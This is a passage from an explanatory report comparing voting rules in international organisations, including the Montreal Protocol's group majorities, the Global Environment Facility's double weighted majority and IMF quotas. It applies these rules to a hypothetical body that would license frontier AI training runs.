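# Double-majority and weighted voting rules between states that hold a technology and states that do not

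## What does a voting rule settle between states that have a technology and states that lack it?

A voting rule in an international organisation sets how many votes each member state casts and how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Choosing the rule is largely a technical matter among states in similar positions, but it becomes political when only some members have the technology that the organisation governs. A technology holder is a state where the technology can be developed or whose companies can develop it. A non-holder lacks that capacity and depends on holders for access. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the holders are the few states where developers can build such models.

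Suppose a company wants to start a training run (the computation that produces a new model) far larger than any before it, and needs permission from an international body of 44 states. The figures in this example are invented. The four holders each pay 15 percent of the body's budget, and the 40 non-holders each pay 1 percent. All four holders favour the run, as do eight non-holders that expect to use the model. The other 32 non-holders think the run is too dangerous.

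The voting rule can change the result even when no state changes its vote. If each state has one vote, permission fails by 12 to 32. If votes are weighted by payments, it passes by 68 to 32. If every member must agree, it fails, and would still fail with 43 states in favour. If permission needs a majority of states and a majority of payments, it has the payments but not the states, so the company may not proceed.

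The result also depends on whether the motion is to permit the run or to ban it. Suppose the company may go ahead unless the body forbids it, and the 32 opponents propose a ban. The ban passes with one vote per state but fails if votes are weighted by payments. It also fails if it needs both majorities, so the run goes ahead, even though the same opinions would have stopped it if the company had needed permission. A rule that makes proposals hard to pass favours whichever side prefers the default, which is the outcome if no proposal passes.

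The problem is much older than AI. *Reconciling Power and Equality in International Organizations* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) recounts a seventeenth-century dispute over the election of a shamash, or synagogue attendant, in the Jewish community of Kremsier, Moravia. Forty of the 45 members backed one candidate. The five opponents were a rich man, his two sons and his two sons-in-law, who together paid 60 percent of the tithes. By long custom, a candidate needed a majority of both people and money. The forty asked their new rabbi, Menahem Mendel Krochmal, to set the custom aside as unfair and unworkable. He upheld it, partly because it was the custom and partly because those who would pay more for the shamash deserved a greater say. The five could therefore block the candidate, but they could not elect their own because they lacked a majority of members.

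Those five formed a blocking coalition, a set of members whose opposition is enough to defeat a proposal. A single member that can do this has a veto. Who can block depends on how votes are distributed and on the threshold, the share of votes needed to pass a proposal. A threshold above one half, such as two-thirds or 85 percent, is called a supermajority. If the 44-state body weighted votes by payment and required 90 percent, each holder would have a veto, but eleven non-holders would have to vote together to block a proposal.

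No existing body could hold this vote, because none has authority to license or halt frontier AI worldwide. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their task is to assess evidence and build shared agreement, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), surveys UN work more widely and covers an ethics standard, reports, pledges and resolutions, but no power to license. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding signatories. The organization will concentrate on partnerships and capacity building, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World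 AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Applying voting rules to frontier AI is therefore an exercise in design, but it has practical relevance. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same month, Stokel-Walker writes, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. They did not help work out the details, which include who would vote on the pace of development.

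### Decision costs and exploitation costs

The usual way of comparing voting rules comes from economics. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask how many members of a group a rational individual would require to agree before the group can act. Let N be the size of the group and Nₐ the number who must agree. Each member i faces two costs, both of which depend on Nₐ.

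The first, Cᵢ, is the harm the member expects from decisions others take against its interests. It falls as Nₐ rises and reaches zero at Nₐ = N, because a member whose consent is required can refuse whatever would hurt it. The second, Dᵢ, is the time and effort of reaching agreement. It rises with Nₐ, steeply near unanimity. A coalition that can replace any one member can drop one that asks too much, but when everyone must consent, each member can hold out for the entire gain. Buchanan and Tullock think agreement in a large group would then be almost impossible. The best rule for member i sets Nₐ at K, the number that minimizes Cᵢ + Dᵢ.

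The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes apply the same reasoning to states in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014). They find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way, and they blame the difficulty of the design problem more than the great powers. They distinguish decision costs (how hard it is to agree) from exploitation costs (how easily the others can outvote a member to its harm), terms set out in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). A higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

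Buchanan and Tullock's original model assumes that individuals choose a rule without knowing who will belong to the winning group. That assumption fits badly here, because holders and non-holders of a technology have a fairly good idea of who will win. Whenever the two groups divide in the 44-state body, holders will lose by 40 to 4 if each state has one vote, and non-holders will lose by 60 to 40 if votes are allocated by payment. No single K suits both groups, which is a reason to change what the body counts as well as how much of it a proposal needs to pass.

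Buchanan and Tullock also recognize that a person whom a vote could severely harm, for example by changing established property rights, may reject any rule short of near-unanimity. That person would rather leave the matter in private hands, despite the drawbacks, than have it decided collectively. A state asked to submit its leading companies' training runs to a vote could easily reason this way.

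### Four families of rule

| Rule | What a proposal needs | What the rule protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The agreement of every member | Each member, against any decision it opposes | Very high decision costs, since one refusal is enough |
| One vote per state | A majority or supermajority of members | The more numerous group, and the body's ability to act | High exploitation costs for a powerful minority, which may stay out |
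| Weighted votes | A majority or supermajority of votes set by size, payment or another measure | The members with the largest weights | High exploitation costs for small members, and weaker compliance |
| Double majority | A majority or supermajority on two separate counts | Each side, against decisions that only the other wants | Higher decision costs than either count alone |

Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a body decides by consensus if no member present formally objects (South Centre, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, 2026). A state can therefore let through a proposal it dislikes by staying silent, and an absent state cannot block one. Other organisations set different thresholds for breaking consensus. In the UN General Assembly, an abstention may be enough to send a text to a recorded vote (Payton, *Consensus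 Procedures in International Organizations*, 2010).

Even under the soft version, decisions are very hard to reach. The WTO has 166 members. In February 2025, 66 of them asked to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the organisation's rulebook, but a few, including South Africa and Türkiye, blocked the request, according to Van den Bossche in *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making*.

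One vote per state makes decisions easier to reach, but they can be hard to carry out when they depend on the states that were outvoted. In 1966 developing countries used their majority in the General Assembly to create a UN Capital Development Fund under their own control. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, reports that it failed, in part because developed countries disliked the voting structure and withheld their money, which the majority could not force them to contribute. A frontier AI body run on equal votes would face a similar difficulty if it needed states with the technology to open their data centres to inspection. Forethought notes that powerful states also made sure in advance that General Assembly resolutions would not be binding.

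Weighted voting, the system of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, addresses that problem by giving more votes to the members whose participation matters most. Its defenders also call it fair. O'Neill and Peleg point out that India has 50,000 citizens for every citizen of Palau, and that rich states can reasonably expect more say over activities they fund. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines argued similarly at the 1945 San Francisco conference, which founded the UN. He said that equal votes gave one citizen of Iceland the voting power of 1,120 Americans, so the great nations had to have a veto. Payton persuasively replies that a rule that really followed population would have put India, Indonesia and Brazil ahead of Britain and France.

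*The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, criticises weighting votes by money. It contrasts the practice with national democracies, where people pay taxes according to their means but vote as equals. The comparison is awkward for defenders of weighting, but it leaves out that a rich state can leave an organisation, or decline to join, more easily than a rich citizen can stop paying taxes.

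A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. O'Neill and Peleg favour a version they call "count and account", in which each state votes once and the organisation counts the votes twice, by number of states and by weight. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, counts states and contributions in this way. The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, uses a two-group majority, which requires a majority within each of two named groups of states.

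A count-and-account majority and a two-group majority can give different results. Suppose two of the four holders in the 44-state body oppose a proposal and all the other members support it. The proposal has the support of 42 states with 70 percent of the money, so it passes by count and account. It fails under a two-group majority because two of the four holders are not a majority of that group.

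From their calculations and a study of UN roll calls, O'Neill and Peleg conclude that requiring two 50 percent thresholds is only slightly more conservative than requiring an ordinary majority of states. For an organisation with varied business, this partly answers the objection that a double majority would block too many proposals. It is weaker evidence for a body whose main question divides holders from non-holders, because the two counts are most likely to disagree on that question.

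### From unanimity to majorities and weights

Early international organisations decided by unanimity, on the view that no sovereign state could be bound against its will. Zamora records that Lord Robert Cecil, speaking for Britain, still insisted on unanimous agreement when the League of Nations Covenant was being drafted. By then, technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries had already adopted majority voting. Forethought explains that unanimity was unworkable for them and that their powers were narrow enough for states to risk losing a vote. Weighted voting goes back at least to 1804, when, according to Zamora, the commission for navigation on the Rhine used it to choose its chief inspector. The large step came in 1944 at Bretton Woods, the conference that created the IMF and the World Bank. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international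 organisations* describes how Western powers claimed higher voting weights there, while weak states feared that later policy changes would go against them. Weighted voting nonetheless remained the least common rule. Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, assembled data on 266 intergovernmental organisations, and Forethought puts the shares after the Second World War at about 45 percent majority voting, 35 percent unanimity and 20 percent weighted voting.

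Developing countries contested the weights in the 1960s and 1970s, though some of them still supported weighted voting in development banks and commodity agreements. In 1974 a UN programme for a "New International Economic Order" called for fairer voting in the IMF and the World Bank, and in 1976 the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus, repeated the demand. That year developing countries also failed to win one vote per state in the new International Fund for Agricultural Development, and they announced that they would "continue to fight" for it everywhere. The fund instead gave 600 votes each to the developed countries, the oil exporters and the other developing countries. The last group held a third of the votes but, according to the pledges Zamora lists, had promised less than 1 percent of the money. The African Development Fund of 1973 had already split its 2,000 votes evenly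 between African members and developed countries. Zamora thinks the developed countries accepted the even split partly because the fund mattered little to their own economies. That reason would not apply to holders of frontier AI if a body had power over their training runs.

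## How does the Montreal Protocol require a majority on both sides?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), halons and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When its parties consider tightening the limits on a chemical, they first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. The same rule applies to decisions about the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries to comply.

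The two groups roughly match the division between states that lack a technology and states that hold it. Under Article 10A, added in 1990, every party must take practicable steps to provide developing countries with the best available substitutes for the chemicals on fair terms.

### Who belongs to each group

The treaty calls the developing-country group "Parties operating under paragraph 1 of Article 5", usually shortened to Article 5 parties. Under the original text, which appears in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) from the British government's publisher, HMSO, a party qualifies if it is a developing country and consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with the amount of each chemical multiplied by a score for how much ozone it destroys. A qualifying party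 may make each cut ten years later than other parties, as long as it stays within the 0.3-kilogram limit.

A country could qualify when the treaty took effect for it, or at any time in the treaty's first ten years. The current wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, gives the closing date as 1 January 1999. (The Ozone Secretariat is the UN office that administers the treaty.)

The treaty does not define a developing country, so the parties agreed on a list at their first meeting, as Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) records. They have since dealt with doubtful cases one at a time. Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan applied for developing-country status, while Slovenia, Malta and Cyprus asked to leave the list, according to the Ozone Secretariat's index of decisions. Neither condition for Article 5 status measures present wealth. In 2026 the Fund's governing committee includes Kuwait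 as an Article 5 party and Kazakhstan as a non-Article 5 party.

### From shares of consumption to two majorities

The 1987 text did not use these groups for voting. Without consensus, the parties could tighten the limits only if two-thirds of those voting agreed and the states in favour accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. This was a count-and-account rule of the kind O'Neill and Peleg favour, except that the account was measured in chemical use instead of money.

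Consumption mattered even more for the largest cut in the original treaty. From July 1998 the parties had to halve their CFC use from its 1986 level, unless two-thirds of those voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A negotiating draft in the Ozone Secretariat's records would have let states with only half of consumption cancel the cut. Under the final text, states with just over a third of consumption could preserve it, whereas states needed just over half to block a new cut on consumption alone.

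The parties dropped the consumption test in London in 1990 but kept the two-thirds requirement. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), which contains the text of the London Amendment, replaces that test with a requirement for a majority of each group among the parties present and voting.

The amendment gives no reason for the change, but the rest of the London package suggests one. According to the law journal article *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change*, developing countries were hesitating to ratify the treaty because of the cost of compliance. In London they obtained the Multilateral Fund, commitments on technology and a vote counted by group. A new paragraph of Article 5 recognised that their capacity to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. Weighting votes by consumption was also a poor way to win their consent, because a country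 qualified for Article 5 status partly by using little of the chemicals, and so had little weight relative to its population.

The old weights would also have shifted as the treaty succeeded. Developed countries had to give up CFCs first, after which most of the remaining consumption would have been in Article 5 countries. Those countries could then have blocked further cuts, while states that had stopped using the chemicals would have added nothing to the consumption count. Requiring a majority of each group avoids this problem because it does not depend on how much any state uses, though the negotiators may not have had this in mind.

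### When a vote binds the parties that lost it

A decision to tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers is an adjustment. Adjustments bind every party, including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

Adjustments can tighten the limits considerably without any party having to ratify them. Under the 1987 schedule, CFC consumption had to fall to 80 percent of its 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. Adjustments adopted in London, and then in Copenhagen in 1992, changed the limits to 25 percent from 1994 and zero from 1996, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) shows. The parties adopted further adjustments in 2018, at the meeting covered by the Ozone Secretariat's *Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*.

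Adding a new chemical or changing the voting rule requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The London Amendment came into force in August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993. The 1993 handbook prints the old voting clause in brackets beside the new one because the 1987 wording still applied to states that had not ratified the amendment.

However, a state that refuses to ratify can lose trade in the controlled chemicals. The parties must ban this trade with states outside the treaty, and under the London text, a state that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. The parties can make an exception if they find that the state is complying anyway. A party that loses a vote on an adjustment can withdraw from the treaty, but only after four years under the first CFC limits and with a year's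 notice, and it would then face the same bans.

Article 5 parties have a further safeguard. If one of them reports that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not come, other parties cannot start the non-compliance procedure against it before the next meeting, which must decide what to do. If that meeting cannot reach consensus, the decision needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority of each group.

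### Seven and seven on the Executive Committee

A committee of 14 parties runs the Multilateral Fund. Under its terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex X*, each group chooses seven members and the full Meeting of the Parties endorses them. Members serve for one year. The chair alternates between the groups every year, and the vice-chair always comes from the other group. The lists below come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/19* for 2025 and *Decision XXXVII/19* for 2026.

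| Year | Article 5 members | Other members | Chair and vice-chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho, Togo | Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden, United States | Italy, Lesotho |
| 2026 | Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho, Mexico | Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan, United States | Lesotho, Australia |

China, which has frontier AI, held a seat among the developing countries in 2025 but has none in 2026. The United States has a seat among the developed countries in both years.

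The committee decides by consensus whenever possible. If all efforts at consensus fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group. When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group of seven.

| Article 5 votes in favour | Other votes in favour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 11 | Passes |
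| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails: no majority of the other group |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | Passes |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | Fails: no majority of the Article 5 group |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails: short of two-thirds |

The separate majorities add little to the two-thirds threshold. Neither group has more than seven votes, so any ten votes in favour must include at least three from each group, and any eleven must include at least four. The requirement therefore changes the result only when one group votes unanimously in favour and exactly three members of the other group join it.

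Any five members can block a proposal, because that leaves at most nine votes in favor. Four members can block it only if they all come from the same group, because the remaining votes then split 7–3, which fails. If three come from one group and one from the other, the remaining ten votes split 6–4 and the proposal passes.

These figures assume that everyone votes. The rule counts only members "present and voting", which in usual UN practice excludes abstentions, so opponents who abstain instead of voting no can help a proposal pass. Suppose all seven Article 5 members and three of the seven non-Article 5 members favour a proposal. If the remaining four vote no, it fails. If two of those four abstain, the non-Article 5 group votes three to two in favour, and the proposal passes by 10 to 2.

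According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, the rule is meant to ensure that neither donors nor recipients dominate the Fund. It stops either group from passing anything alone, although four donors can block a project that the other ten members want. The committee needs the same majorities to amend its rules of procedure, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, and the full Meeting must then endorse the change.

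### The full Meeting of the Parties

The separate majorities matter much more in the full Meeting, where the groups are very unequal in size. *The Multilateral Fund* (Reed, 2011), a presentation from the Fund's secretariat, lists 144 eligible Article 5 countries, when every country in the world had joined the treaty. By 2020 the Fund was supporting nearly 150, according to *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (MOPAN, 2020), an assessment by a network of donor governments. That leaves about 50 countries in the other group.

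In round figures, the Protocol has 150 Article 5 parties and 50 others. If all of them vote, a two-thirds majority is 134 votes. Under that rule alone, the Article 5 parties could pass a proposal that every other party opposed, with 16 votes to spare. Because the Protocol also requires a majority within each group, they need the support of at least 26 of the other 50 parties. Twenty-five of those parties, an eighth of the membership, can therefore block a proposal that the remaining 175 support.

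With 150 Article 5 parties and 50 others voting, the separate-majority test gives Article 5 parties no extra protection. Even if all 50 others vote in favour, a proposal needs 84 Article 5 votes to reach the two-thirds threshold of 134, and 84 is more than half of 150. The threshold itself protects Article 5 parties, since any 67 of them can block a proposal. Although the group majorities were part of a package meant to bring developing countries into the Protocol, at today's numbers they mainly protect developed countries. Article 5 parties still gained from the end of the consumption test, which would have let states with just over half of consumption block a cut, however few they were.

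### Spending the money and setting the budget

The Multilateral Fund pays the "incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to a safer chemical. It also pays to close factories that make ozone-depleting chemicals and to train technicians and customs officers. The Fund works mainly through the World Bank and three UN agencies.

The Executive Committee decides which kinds of project are eligible, divides the money among the agencies and approves country programmes. Under its terms of reference, it also assesses projects with incremental costs above $500,000, and a country can ask it to review a decision on a smaller one. Reed explains that countries may not speak for their own projects at its meetings, so the agencies present them. By 2011 the committee had made 6,327 project approvals worth $2.6 billion. More recently, it has approved $174.5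 million for first-stage plans in 91 countries to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). HFCs are greenhouse gases that the parties brought under the treaty with the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

Every three years, the full Meeting sets the budget that the committee spends, and the non-Article 5 parties pay shares based on the scale the UN uses for its own dues. In November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029. The Ozone Secretariat reports that only $360 million of this is new money and the other $335 million is carried over from earlier budgets. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed sum covers 41 to 57 percent of the estimate. The Secretariat still calls the package adequate, and the size of the carry-over gives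 donors some grounds for saying that the Fund should first spend what it has.

A budget vote would need a majority of both groups, so recipients cannot outvote donors and make them pay more. If the parties make no decision, the Fund has no new budget, which also favours donors. But a deadlock would hurt donors too, because Article 5 parties can cite missing money as a reason for not complying. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that at the end of 2020, after four days of online talks, the parties avoided a gap by letting the Fund use its unspent money as an interim budget.

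### Whether the committee has ever voted

As of July 2011, the Executive Committee had never used its voting rule. Reed told a workshop for the designers of the Green Climate Fund that the committee's decisions "have always been taken by consensus". MOPAN, whose assessment covers 2017 to mid-2019, also credits consensus for the Fund's elaborate rules, which parties with very different priorities had negotiated and revised. The assessment does not address whether the committee had held a vote since 2011. The Ozone Secretariat's description of committee decisions as "reached by a two-thirds majority vote" refers to the fallback rule. For at least the committee's first two decades, the ten-vote threshold and the group majorities could affect its decisions only through what members expected to happen if consensus failed.

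## How does the Global Environment Facility count both states and money?

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for work on biodiversity, climate change, polluted waters, degraded land and toxic chemicals, mainly in developing countries. Like the Multilateral Fund, its members include states that mostly pay and states that mostly receive money, but it does not sort them into two voting groups. If its governing Council cannot agree, a proposal needs what the GEF calls a double weighted majority, which means its supporters must make up 60 percent of all participating states and together have paid 60 percent of all the money.

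### From World Bank pilot to separate institution

The idea for the GEF came from a French proposal in 1989, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 May* (2026). Two years later the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme set up the GEF as a pilot with about $1 billion. The Bank housed and administered it. Developing countries objected to the Bank's weighted voting, which ties a member's votes to its share of the Bank's capital, and called for democratic decision-making instead. In March 1994 representatives of 73 countries adopted a new founding document, the Instrument, which made the GEF a separate institution.

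The timing probably helped the developing countries. The 1992 UN conventions on climate change and biodiversity needed a body to channel money to poorer members, and both called for a restructured GEF. Donors that wanted the GEF to do this work therefore had a reason to give up the Bank's voting rule. The preamble to the Instrument, in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), lists governance that is "transparent and democratic in nature" as one aim of the restructuring.

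The World Bank still holds the GEF's money as trustee, and its own executive directors, who have weighted votes, must adopt the resolution for each new round of funding.

### Thirty-two seats and 186 states

The Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each represents a constituency of one or more states. The last two seats are hard to fit into fixed groups. The Instrument counts them among 18 recipient constituencies, but the rules of procedure, GEF (2024), group them with the non-recipients when recipients and non-recipients take turns supplying the Council's elected co-chair.

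Under paragraph 26 of the Instrument, the Council decides by consensus. If all practicable efforts to reach consensus on a matter of substance fail, any member can demand a formal vote. Members then cast the votes of the states they represent, so the number of seats on each side does not matter. A member who represents ten states has ten votes in the count of states and can split them, for example six to four, if those states disagree.

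Seats still matter for the quorum, which is two-thirds of the members, or 22. In principle, the 14 developed-country members or the 16 developing-country members could prevent a vote by staying away.

The GEF also has an Assembly of all participants, which meets every four years and decides by consensus, with no vote if consensus fails. Any change to the Instrument needs the Assembly's approval, so one state can block a change to the voting rule even if all the others want it.

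### Why this is not a majority of donors and a majority of recipients

The GEF counts donor and recipient states together, and separately counts the money contributed, regardless of how many donors gave it. People often describe this rule as a majority of donors plus a majority of recipients, which is closer to the Montreal Protocol's rule.

Some states also both contribute to the GEF and qualify for its money. Climate Funds Update's *Global Environment Facility (GEF)* lists Brazil, China, India and Nigeria among the contributors to GEF-8, the funding round for 2022–2026, and all four are eligible for GEF money. Uzbekistan pledged $4.5 million in October 2026, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports, a few months after the Council approved a project there. The GEF only has to add each state's vote to one total and its payments to the other, whereas a rule that divided states into two groups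 would have to assign each of them to one group.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports 186 participants in June 2026. Sixty percent of 186 is 111.6, so a proposal needs 112 states, and any 75 can block it. An earlier edition of Climate Funds Update's fund profile lists 40 contributing countries, which leaves about 146 participants that have paid nothing. The table uses these figures to compare the GEF's rule with a two-group majority of contributors and non-contributors. The shares of money in its last two rows are invented.

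| States in favour | Total states | Share of money | GEF rule | Two-group majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 contributors and 72 others | 112 | 100% | Passes | Fails: 72 of 146 is not a majority |
| All 40 contributors and 71 others | 111 | 100% | Fails: one state short | Fails: 71 of 146 is not a majority |
| 10 large contributors and all 146 others | 156 | 61% | Passes | Fails: 10 of 40 is not a majority |
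| 30 smaller contributors and all 146 others | 176 | 39% | Fails: too little money | Passes |

The common description of the rule as a two-group majority is almost right for states that have paid nothing, but only by coincidence. When all 40 contributors favour a proposal, 75 of the other 146 states can block it, compared with 73 under a two-group majority. If the contributors are divided, non-contributors have more influence than the description suggests. With only the ten large contributors in favour, a proposal would need support from 102 of the 146 non-contributors, or 70 percent.

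The description is badly wrong for donors. In the last row, ten large donors defeat a proposal that the other 30 donors and every state that has paid nothing support. All 40 donors together are too few to block a proposal on the count of states, so only the count of money protects them.

### How much money it takes to block

Donors had pledged about $24.9 billion since the GEF began, of which about $1.2 billion had not arrived, according to the trustee's financial report for September 2025, GEF (2025). That leaves roughly $23.7 billion in actual payments. Donors that have paid 40 percent of this, about $9.5 billion, can block a proposal. (The true figure is slightly different, because the rule also gives credit for some separate financing during the pilot.)

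To block a decision alone, a donor would therefore need to have paid about twice the $4.64 billion in new money that all donors together gave to GEF-8. Almost certainly none has, so no state has a veto. A few of the largest donors could plausibly reach the threshold together. States that have paid nothing can never block a decision on the count of money, but together they have more than enough votes to block one on the count of states.

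Both percentages are calculated from all participants and their contributions, including those that do not vote. An abstention or absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, whereas under the Montreal Protocol an opponent that abstains can help a proposal pass. If donors responsible for 15 percent of the money do not vote, supporters must have paid 60 of the remaining 85 percentage points, or 71 percent of the money contributed by those voting.

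The GEF's chief executive normally endorses a project once the Council has approved the work programme that contains it. But if just four of the 32 Council members think the project breaches the GEF's rules and ask for a review, it can go ahead only if the full Council finds that it complies. Without consensus, that finding would presumably need 60 percent of both the states and the money, so opponents with 40 percent of the money could stop the project.

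### Past payments keep their weight

The Global Environment Facility counts everything a state has paid since the pilot. A donor that stops paying keeps the weight from its past contributions, but its share of the total falls as others pay more. Suppose a donor has provided 20 percent of the $23.7 billion and never pays again, while the others pay $4.5 billion every four years. Its share would fall to about 17 percent after one round and to 10 percent after 21 years.

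New donors, by contrast, have less voting weight than their share of new money. A first-time donor that gave $500 million to a $4.5 billion round would provide 11 percent of the new money but have less than 2 percent of the weight. If a body for frontier AI counted contributions this way, states that paid early would keep an advantage over states that became technology holders later.

This guarantees donors that recipients cannot take away their influence as soon as a budget is cut. It also makes voting weight a poor incentive to pay. The draft resolution for the new funding round, GEF (2025), confirms that only actual contributions count, so an unpaid pledge earns no votes. But a large donor loses little voting weight by not paying. In late 2025 the United States owed $88.0 million from GEF-2, a round that began in 1998, and $150.2 million from GEF-8, together more than 99 percent of all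 arrears, according to the trustee's funding paper, GEF (2025). Paying both sums in full would raise the US share of contributions by less than one percentage point.

The GEF instead includes arrears in the amount it plans to spend in the next round, so that demand for the money will encourage donors to pay (GEF, 2025). The GEF-2 debt suggests that this does not always work.

### The wait for a formal vote

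If a member demands a formal vote, the rules of procedure require that all members first receive the written motion, and the vote can take place only at the next Council meeting. The Council holds two regular meetings a year, so the delay is usually about six months.

The actual meeting dates are unevenly spaced. A motion distributed at the June 2026 meeting would have to wait almost eight months, until the meeting that begins in the week of 25 January 2027. A motion distributed at that meeting could be voted on in the week of 14 June, less than five months later. The chief executive and the elected co-chair can also call a special meeting for an urgent decision, with four weeks' notice, so a member that wants a quick vote depends on their cooperation.

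A fund that awards grants may reasonably wait half a year for another chance to agree. The same delay would be a problem for a frontier AI body if a developer could start or finish a training run in the meantime without prior permission.

The Council can act faster when nobody objects. The chief executive may send members a proposed decision and give them at least two weeks to respond. Silence counts as consent, but a decision with financial implications needs replies from two-thirds of the members. If even one member objects, the matter goes to the next meeting.

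It is unclear whether the Council has ever held a formal vote. Any vote should be on public record, because members vote by roll call and the chairs' summary must record each state's vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the June 2026 meeting mentions no formal vote, even on a disputed agreement with the new treaty on high-seas biodiversity. Many members wanted to approve the draft without further comments because negotiators had struck a delicate balance, while others wanted to invite comments first. After overnight consultations, the Council agreed to invite comments, and one member asked for the meeting report to reflect the support for the existing text. An account of the December 2025 meeting by IISD, the Bulletin's publisher, also mentions no vote, although the Council appointed an interim chief executive there. Two meetings are weak evidence about a Council that has met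 71 times, but they fit a practice of negotiating until no member insists on a formal vote.

### Donors negotiate the money first

Donors replenish the fund every four years, and much of the bargaining takes place before the Council's voting rule could apply. Contributors negotiate the size of the round and the GEF's priorities, usually over four meetings. To take part as a contributor in GEF-9, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, a state had to contribute at least 4.5 million special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), or about $6.1 million at 2025 exchange rates. Uzbekistan later pledged less than that. After the negotiations, the Council considers the package and the World Bank's directors adopt it.

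Recipients could refuse to endorse the priorities, but they would risk delaying their own funding. As with the Multilateral Fund, they also cannot force donors to pay by outvoting them. Under the draft resolution, GEF-9 takes effect when donors responsible for 60 percent of the promised contributions have deposited formal commitments. It cannot take effect below that share, however many states commit, although the trustee can use some advance contributions once commitments reach 20 percent.

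The Council endorsed an initial $3.9 billion for GEF-9 in June 2026 (GEF, 2026), and several members said they were disappointed by the amount. Further pledges brought the total close to $4.4 billion in October. According to the GEF, pledges from Denmark and South Korea at COP31, the UN climate conference in November, then took the total above $4.5 billion.

The new total of $4.5 billion is about 3 or 15 percent below the previous round, depending on what it includes. GEF-8 came to $5.3 billion, including money carried over from earlier rounds and expected investment income. If the $4.5 billion is all new pledges, it is about 3 percent below the $4.64 billion that donors newly gave to GEF-8. If it also includes other money, it is about 15 percent below the full $5.3 billion.

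The US position on GEF-9 is unclear. The announcements of new pledges in October and November name Britain, Spain, Uzbekistan, Denmark and South Korea, but not the United States. Even if the United States pays nothing in this round, its earlier payments will still give it weight in any formal vote.

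## How does weighted voting work at the IMF and the World Bank?

The World Bank still uses the weighted voting that developing countries rejected for the GEF, and the IMF uses a very similar system. The Bank lends for development, while the IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. In both, a member's votes depend mainly on how much capital it has committed. Most decisions depend only on these votes, but a few also depend on how many members agree.

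### From a country's economy to its votes

Each IMF member has a quota, which sets how much it must pay in. The quota also largely determines its votes, how much it can normally borrow, and its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the IMF creates. An SDR is a reserve asset that governments hold alongside dollars and gold, and it is also the IMF's unit of account. Its value follows a basket of major currencies and was about $1.34 in 2026.

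The starting point for quotas is a formula that members agreed in 2008. The IMF's *Quota Reform* (2016) gives its four weights, which produce a calculated share for each member:

Calculated share ∝ (0.50Y + 0.30O + 0.15V + 0.05R)^0.95

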